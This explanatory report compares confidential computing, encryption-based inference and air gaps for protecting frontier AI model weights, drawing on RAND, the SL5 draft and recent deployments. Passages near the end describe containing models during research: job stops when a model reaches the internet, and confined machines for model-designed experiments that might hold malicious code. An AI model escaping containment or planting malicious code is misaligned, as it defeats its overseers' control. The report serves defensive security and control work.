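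None of these benchmarks measured training across several servers, which is how developers train frontier models. In confidential mode, traffic between servers has to pass through the CPU at each end. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second on the encrypted path between a CPU and a GPU, far less than NVLink carries.

The 10 to 13% figure therefore applies to a single server, and a frontier training run would probably lose more. Even 10 to 13% would add $20–26 million to the nearly $200 million that RAND cites for training Gemini Ultra. The newer method that lets a GPU join the virtual machine's TEE could restore direct transfers if network cards also support it, but nobody has published measurements of this.

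### Computing on encrypted numbers

With homomorphic encryption, a server can add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and only the holder of the key can read the results. Each multiplication reduces how much more calculation an encrypted number can support, so the server must regularly refresh the numbers in a slow step called bootstrapping. Language models also use other functions, which the server has to approximate with long sums of products.

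Researchers can now run small language models this way, but very slowly. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-2-7B took 33 seconds to generate each token on eight RTX 4090 GPUs. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports just under 100 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B.

Processing the prompt is also slow. Themis, an open-source system built by Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), took 366 seconds to process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B on one H100. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the time for a prompt of that length to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 21.6 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000s. It cites 20 seconds for a specialised system by Park and colleagues.

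In Asad and Grunseid's tests, the unprotected Qwen3-8B took 5.48 milliseconds per token on one B200 serving 64 requests at once. Park and colleagues' 33 seconds per token is about 6,000 times as long. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take more than four and a half hours instead of less than three seconds. The ratio is only approximate because the hardware and models differ, but better GPUs would not come close to eliminating the difference.

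These systems also do little to prevent weight theft, because they encrypt the customer's prompt but usually leave the weights unencrypted on the server. Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public. Yu and colleagues aim to hide them from the customer, but an intruder on the server could still copy them.

A developer could encrypt the weights as well. The server would then have to multiply two encrypted numbers where it now multiplies an encrypted number by a plain one, which takes longer. Decrypting each answer would also require a key, and if the weights were encrypted under the same key, an intruder who stole it could decrypt the weights too. The developer would still have to protect an online machine that holds this small key.

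### Splitting the weights between servers

Secure multiparty computation divides a secret among several machines. To hide a weight *w* from two servers, the developer picks a random number *r*, gives *r* to one server and *w − r* to the other, and does all arithmetic on numbers of a fixed length so that neither share reveals anything about *w*. Each server can add its shares without contacting the other. To multiply shared numbers, the servers exchange disguised values and use up random numbers prepared in advance.

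Splitting the weights between two servers suits weight theft better, because a thief would have to break into both. But it achieves little if the servers aren't independent, for example if the same stolen administrator account opens both.

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) ran LLaMA-3.1-8B on a 64-token input in 10.6 seconds, using one GPU for each of the two parties. Preparing the run took another 6.6 seconds and produced 160 gigabytes of key material that the servers could use only once. *FuseFSS* normally treats the weights as public and hides only the input. The method also works with split weights, but that would probably take longer.

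Moving the servers apart to make them more independent also slows the computation. BERT-large, a much smaller model, took 3 seconds in the test, and Ma and colleagues estimated that it would take 23.4 seconds over a long-distance network. Their security proof applies only if both servers follow the protocol, and an intruder who controlled one might not.

*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to secure hosted models, found that most tests of cryptographic inference only go up to models about the size of BERT, which has a few hundred million parameters at most. Even an 8-billion-parameter model is less than 0.3% the size of Kimi K3. Homomorphic encryption is therefore still not ready for running large models, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025, and neither is multiparty computation.

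### What an air gap takes away

VIDIZMO's *Air-Gapped AI*, a software vendor's guide for ordinary companies, sorts the functions of an AI system into those that keep working offline, those that need a manual process and those that stop. Running and training a model can both continue offline, with the GPUs at full speed. An air gap could therefore require less computing power for training than confidential computing.

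Air-gapped servers cannot serve the public, so a developer that wants to keep selling access to a model must put a copy of its weights on connected servers. Air-gapping can still protect unreleased models, but the developer then needs separate isolated and connected sites and has less freedom to move spare GPUs between them.

Someone has to manually download software updates outside, check them, carry them across and install them. Staff inside also need their own copies of code libraries and documentation, as well as local systems for logins and monitoring. Allganize's *The Hidden Cost of Air-Gap AI* (2026), another vendor's article, describes air-gapped AI as cheap to buy and "expensive to keep fresh". It concerns companies that buy models from someone else. A frontier developer makes its own models but still has to update the software they run on.

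Incoming data has to cross the gap the same way. At about four bytes each, 30 trillion tokens of text would take up 120 terabytes and fit on six 20-terabyte drives, so carrying text is easy. Video could take far more space, and staff would have to check every drive. Training that normally has a model browse live websites would have to use saved copies instead.

Isolating the network makes remote access much harder. The SL5 draft's *Security Architecture Overview* lets remote offices join the isolated network but requires each one to meet the same requirements as the main site, including the applicable US intelligence guidance on physical security. The developer would have to turn every office on the network into a secure facility, and engineers could not fix faults from home.

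Shakudo, which sells AI software, points out that a developer with an isolated site also can't rent cloud machines when its own machines fail, so the developer has to provide spare GPUs and backup servers.

There appears to be no published estimate of what all these protections would cost a frontier developer. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* gives the closest figure, which covers only the parts needed to suppress covert channels at a guarded site. It estimates, from a three-week research project, that these parts would cost less than 1% as much as the computers. The design tolerates leaks of a few thousand bits per second, which is slow for stealing weights but fast enough for stealing an encryption key. The estimate leaves out wages, slower research and lost sales, which are probably the largest costs of an air gap.

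*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy research institute IAPS, argues that building in security features from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding them later. Developers are now planning data centres worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so putting off a decision about air-gapping them could make the air gap considerably more expensive.

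## Expert standards and systems in use

The two most detailed public plans for protecting frontier model weights are RAND's 2024 report and the SL5 Task Force's 2026 draft standard. Both call for confidential computing and isolation. RAND mainly applies them to different copies of a model, while the task force wants both on the same machines. AI companies have mostly announced one or the other, depending on whom they want to keep out.

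### Where RAND places each protection

RAND lists example measures for each of its five security levels. Each level keeps the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Encryption and confidential computing | Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Encryption with at least 128-bit keys, as a best effort | None |
| SL2 | Encryption with at least 256-bit keys, held in a key management system | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
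| SL3 | Nothing new | Dedicated machines, with an isolated network as one of three ways for staff to work with the weights |
| SL4 | Confidential computing, "when available" | Separate storage with few connections and a hardware limit on output |
| SL5 | A device like an HSM that holds the whole model, or an isolated network | A completely isolated network, or such a device |

RAND sets three conditions for confidential computing at SL4. The TEE must resist physical attacks. The key to the weights must be generated inside the TEE and never leave it. The TEE must run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's response.

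GPUs did not meet the first condition in 2024, and Nvidia still excludes physical attacks from its threat model. The usual form of key release fails the second condition because the data key comes from a service outside the TEE. A developer who sets up confidential computing in the normal way can therefore still fall short of SL4.

At SL5, RAND offers a choice between a completely isolated network and a new kind of HSM that holds the weights themselves as well as the key. On the isolated network, several people must approve anything that leaves, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave each month. The HSM's hardware would allow the model to answer questions and undergo limited fine-tuning, but would have no way to output the weights.

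RAND expects developers to train models in the isolated network and to put every copy that serves users in one of these devices. A finished model would leave the isolated network only inside such a device.

This device would be a much stricter form of confidential computing than Nvidia's. On an Nvidia GPU, the approved software determines what leaves the TEE, so a flaw in that software can release the weights. RAND wants the hardware to enforce the restriction, but RAND knew of no existing device of this kind.

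RAND also concluded that nobody could yet use off-the-shelf products and standard practice to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Nvidia's hardware has improved since 2024, but the attacks of 2025 and 2026 give little reason to reverse that judgement.

### How far the experts agreed

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government security specialists, six security experts from industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats. RAND revised its lists of measures over several rounds of comments, but it warns that not every expert supported every measure.

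The experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights. They expected a major improvement in the near term but did not consider the technology ready for production in mid-2024. Their agreement did not cover whether it could replace isolation. The interviews also took place before researchers built cheap interposers for DDR5 memory and published most of the recent attacks on SEV-SNP.

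Experts disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the second group is right, an air gap would also fail at SL5, and the choice between confidential computing and air-gapping would matter mainly against less determined attackers.

### A network without customers

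The SL5 Task Force began work in March 2025. That May, Thiergart (2025) described it in *Security* as a group of about 40 people. By March 2026, its technical track alone had 100 members, including security engineers from frontier AI companies. The draft standard's acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, with the caveat that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

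The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Version 0.1 therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips.

Thiergart and colleagues intend their air-gapped network for an AI company whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. They argue that such models will be more valuable for research inside the company than for serving customers. The network therefore contains no publicly accessible systems.

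This assumption removes the largest drawback of an air gap, which is losing the public service. It also means the draft offers little guidance on protecting a model that customers use over the internet, the case where a developer most needs an alternative to an air gap.

The weight enclaves inside this network handle all work that needs the weights, including training, inference and research into how a model works internally. Only tested and signed programs may run in the enclaves, and staff may not write and run code there interactively. Experiments designed by a model run outside the enclave on a confined machine, so malicious code in them would have no direct access to the weights.

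### A limit on outgoing data

The model's answers still have to leave the enclave for the surrounding network. Thiergart and colleagues require hardware that limits how fast data can leave, so that copying the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the theft. Their draft does not set a figure, but RAND suggests, as an example for SL4, that the data leaving in a year should total no more than 5% of the size of the weights. For Kimi K3, this would be 78 gigabytes a year, or about 20,000 bits per second. An answer of 100 tokens per second needs up to 1,700 bits per second, so the connection could carry about a dozen answers at once.

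Even that may be too generous. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the full file, because a compressed or partial copy might still be useful. Under that assumption, the connection could carry only about one answer at a time.

A developer could serve more customers by running many installations, each with its own copy of the weights and its own limit. But an attacker who controlled 1,000 of them could take a different part of the weights from each and have all of Kimi K3 in about a week.

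The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly over such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work. Judging by the figures, a strict limit seems incompatible with a large public service but could work for a research network that needs few outputs.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to save bandwidth. The enclave could remove the model's written reasoning before sending an answer, or combine many results into one. The protected model could also send only the plan for an experiment and let a less capable model outside the enclave run it.

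Anything too large for the connection has to travel on encrypted physical media. This requirement could rule out training one model at several sites, because the sites must regularly exchange corrections to the weights, and these can be as large as the weights themselves. The draft mentions carrying the corrections between sites once a day but calls the idea speculative.

The limit would not stop a data key from leaking, but the SL5 design also keeps the encrypted weights behind the air gap, so a thief outside would have nothing to decrypt.

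RAND's limit for an isolated network at SL5 is oddly loose compared with its limit at SL4. It allows 50 gigabytes a month, so removing Kimi K3's weights would take 31 months, compared with 20 years under the 5% limit at SL4. The extra protection at SL5 comes from the people who must approve each removal.

### What the SL5 draft asks of AI chips

The draft requires confidential computing even behind the air gap, to protect the weights if malware takes over a host or if someone taps the link between two chips or physically attacks a chip. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists digital access to air-gapped networks as a possible attack route, and GoldenJackal's USB malware shows that this can happen.

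Thiergart and colleagues want each AI chip to protect itself without relying on its host server. The chip needs a built-in identity and a store for keys that the host cannot read. It must block the host's access to its memory before decrypting anything, and encrypt the data again before restoring that access. It must also encrypt its links to other chips, check the signature on every program it runs, and resist tampering wherever it holds unencrypted data.

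According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short in two ways. They depend on a TEE in the CPU to isolate memory and verify code, and Nvidia's threat model excludes physical attacks. The dependence on the CPU matters more against a remote attacker, since the published software attacks on SEV-SNP go through the CPU.

Current chips also have no defence against what the draft calls composition attacks, in which a hostile host combines approved operations in a harmful order. For example, one approved operation might copy data between two areas of memory and another might send out the contents of the second area. Each is harmless in normal use, but a hostile host could copy the weights into the second area and then send them out.

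The chip could prevent this by checking the whole sequence of operations, as *Ascend-CC* proposes. Alternatively, the developer could merge the operations into a few larger programs and verify that no program or combination of programs leaks data. The second method needs no help from the chip's manufacturer but makes the developer's software more complicated.

Chip designers need years to develop new security features, so the draft urges AI companies to approach manufacturers while they are still planning their chips. Its open questions include whether suitable chips will arrive in time. A developer could build the air gap today with existing equipment but could not buy AI chips that meet the draft's requirements.

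Other open questions concern the air gap more than the chips. The task force does not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. It is also unsure whether a company can credibly certify its own secure buildings, as government agencies normally do.

### NIST and the Foundation for American Innovation

The US government has not yet settled on an approach. The public comment period for Guo and Tomlinson's draft on AI data centres, which is groundwork for later security guidelines, ended on 25 September 2026. The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, the supply chain and the staff to a separate project, although an air gap depends heavily on all three.

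Guo and Tomlinson describe a data centre connected to outside systems. Its storage often takes in data from those systems and may share models with outside parties. The access zone, where outside traffic enters, does much more than in a scientific supercomputer. An air gap would cut these connections or replace them with manual transfers, so guidelines based on this design will probably focus on making connected systems safer.

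NIST's draft on confidential computing, by Bartock and colleagues, is also in its first public version. It describes a real prototype, but one of its three authors works for Intel, which sells the technology, so the draft is not an independent test of Intel's hardware.

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by the American think tank Foundation for American Innovation, finds that widely used security standards were written for other kinds of data centre. Many of them depend on defenders being able to inspect traffic as it enters or leaves. In an AI training cluster, most traffic runs between the chips, where defenders have no practical place to inspect it.

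The think tank recommends isolating the management network, which administrators use to control the machines. It also recommends that developers guard checkpoint storage as closely as their most sensitive systems, because every checkpoint is a portable copy of the model. Isolating only the management network is a compromise that still lets developers offer a public service. It would make an administrator's stolen password harder to use from outside, but would not stop an attack through the program that answers customers.

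### Models on other people's machines

The clearest commercial use of confidential computing is on servers that a model's developer doesn't control. Some companies want to run a closed model in their own buildings to keep their data there. The developer then has to deliver the weights without letting the customer copy them.

In May 2026, Nvidia announced two such arrangements on Dell servers. The AI developer SpaceXAI will offer its latest models, with confidential computing protecting the weights and the customer's data. Google's Gemini was already available in preview through Google Distributed Cloud, a version of Google's cloud that runs in a customer's own data centre. Dell's *Choice Without Compromise* identifies the model as Gemini 3 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line.

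These customers have the physical access that Nvidia, Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models. An allow-list of approved chips would not help, since the chips in the customer's server have to be on it. A dishonest customer could attach an interposer and take as long as needed to extract the data key. The developer relies on the contract and on choosing its customers carefully, and a state could try to get around both by buying a server through a front company.

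The arrangement is stronger against a remote attacker, but it makes the developer depend on every customer to install firmware updates promptly, unless the developer's key service withholds keys from machines with outdated firmware.

Cloud companies offer similar protection on rented machines. A proposal for a new standard from ITU-T (2026), the United Nations' telecommunications standards body, cites confidential GPU services from Microsoft Azure and Alibaba Cloud. It also cites Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes requests from Apple devices without retaining users' data. Apple built that system mainly to protect users' privacy, so it is weaker evidence of how well a TEE protects model weights.

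### Training without the internet

OpenAI now isolates models for a different reason, to contain them during research, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. OpenAI can also stop the output of a research job within 35 seconds of giving the order. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported in October that the company had begun isolating models after a series of incidents.

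OpenAI's main aim here is to contain the model. Blocking the model's internet access does not by itself create an air gap that keeps attackers out, because administrators may still be able to log in to its servers from elsewhere. An attacker who stole an administrator's password could use the same connection to steal the model.

The emergency stop would help somewhat against theft. In 35 seconds, a one-gigabit-per-second connection can carry 4.4 gigabytes, or about 0.3% of Kimi K3's weights. However, the 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order, so the stop helps only if OpenAI notices the theft early, and a data key is small enough to be stolen almost at once.

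The change is better evidence about the drawbacks of an air gap. One drawback is that models must be trained without live websites, and a leading developer has decided it can accept this.

### Attestation without a connection

A developer can combine the two protections, because a machine can prove its identity without an internet connection. Attestation works as it does online, except that the verifier and the key service have to be inside the isolated network. Staff also have to carry in the lists of approved firmware and revoked certificates, which a connected verifier would download.

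The lists become outdated between updates. If staff update them once a month, the site could trust a revoked chip for up to a month. The risk is small in a developer's own isolated data centre, where a remote attacker can't deliver a forged report.

The risk is greater when an isolated site belongs to a customer. Without a connection, the developer can't run the key service from its own offices, so it has to place the service in the customer's building, perhaps inside a hardware security module (HSM). It then can't see who requests the key or withdraw permission remotely. The combination still protects the weights well against remote thieves, but the developer has to trust the customer more than it would with a connected server.

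The Gemini preview on Dell servers may not combine confidential computing with air-gapping. Nvidia's announcement and Fierce Network's *Dell builds a sovereign AI stack for the on-prem era* both describe it as on-premises, which means only that the servers are in the customer's building, and they could still be connected to the internet. Google sells a version of Distributed Cloud that works fully disconnected, so an air-gapped installation with confidential computing is plausible, but neither source confirms one.

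### What adoption says about security

ITU-T's proposal describes confidential computing as "validated by industry deployments". These deployments show that the technology works with real models and that some companies find its cost and risk acceptable. A capable state might steal the weights without anyone noticing, so the deployments don't establish that the technology would withstand such an attack.

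The examples also involve less risk than they appear to. SpaceXAI had only announced a plan, and Google had announced a preview of one of its cheaper models. A developer might accept a moderate risk of losing a model it expects to replace within months, but refuse the same risk for its most capable unreleased model. The announcements come from companies that sell the products, so they are better evidence of demand than of security.

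OpenAI made its decision in response to incidents with its own models, and it still sells access to finished models over the internet. The decision is therefore not evidence that isolation stops thieves.

### The case for staying connected

RAND makes the best argument for a connected but confidential system. It considers its proposed HSM-like device "far more robust than other approaches" in its report, including the completely isolated network. Staff and programs on an isolated network may still be able to read the weights. With the device, nobody could do more than send it a few predetermined kinds of request, and there would be fewer settings to get wrong.

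RAND cites as a precedent certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites. They keep their most important private keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), and those keys support services for the whole internet without anyone needing to be able to read them. A model could in principle work the same way, answering millions of people while its weights never leave the hardware.

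Pattern Labs and Anthropic's minimal program for a TEE comes closest to this on existing hardware, but the program must have no flaw that would release the weights.

A developer that sells access to a model needs at least one connected copy, and a thief will look for whichever copy is easiest to steal. An air gap around the training site therefore does not protect the weights if the connected copy is poorly defended. Money spent on securing that copy might do more good than a stricter air gap around the others. This reasoning does not apply to unreleased models, which have no copy serving customers.

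RAND's argument is convincing for the device it describes but much less convincing for the products now on sale. A hardware security module (HSM) performs a few simple operations on small pieces of data, whereas a device for a frontier model would have to accept almost any text or image and coordinate many chips at high speed. RAND does not resolve how such devices would share weights, or how to stop someone from reconstructing the weights from the model's answers or fine-tuning results.
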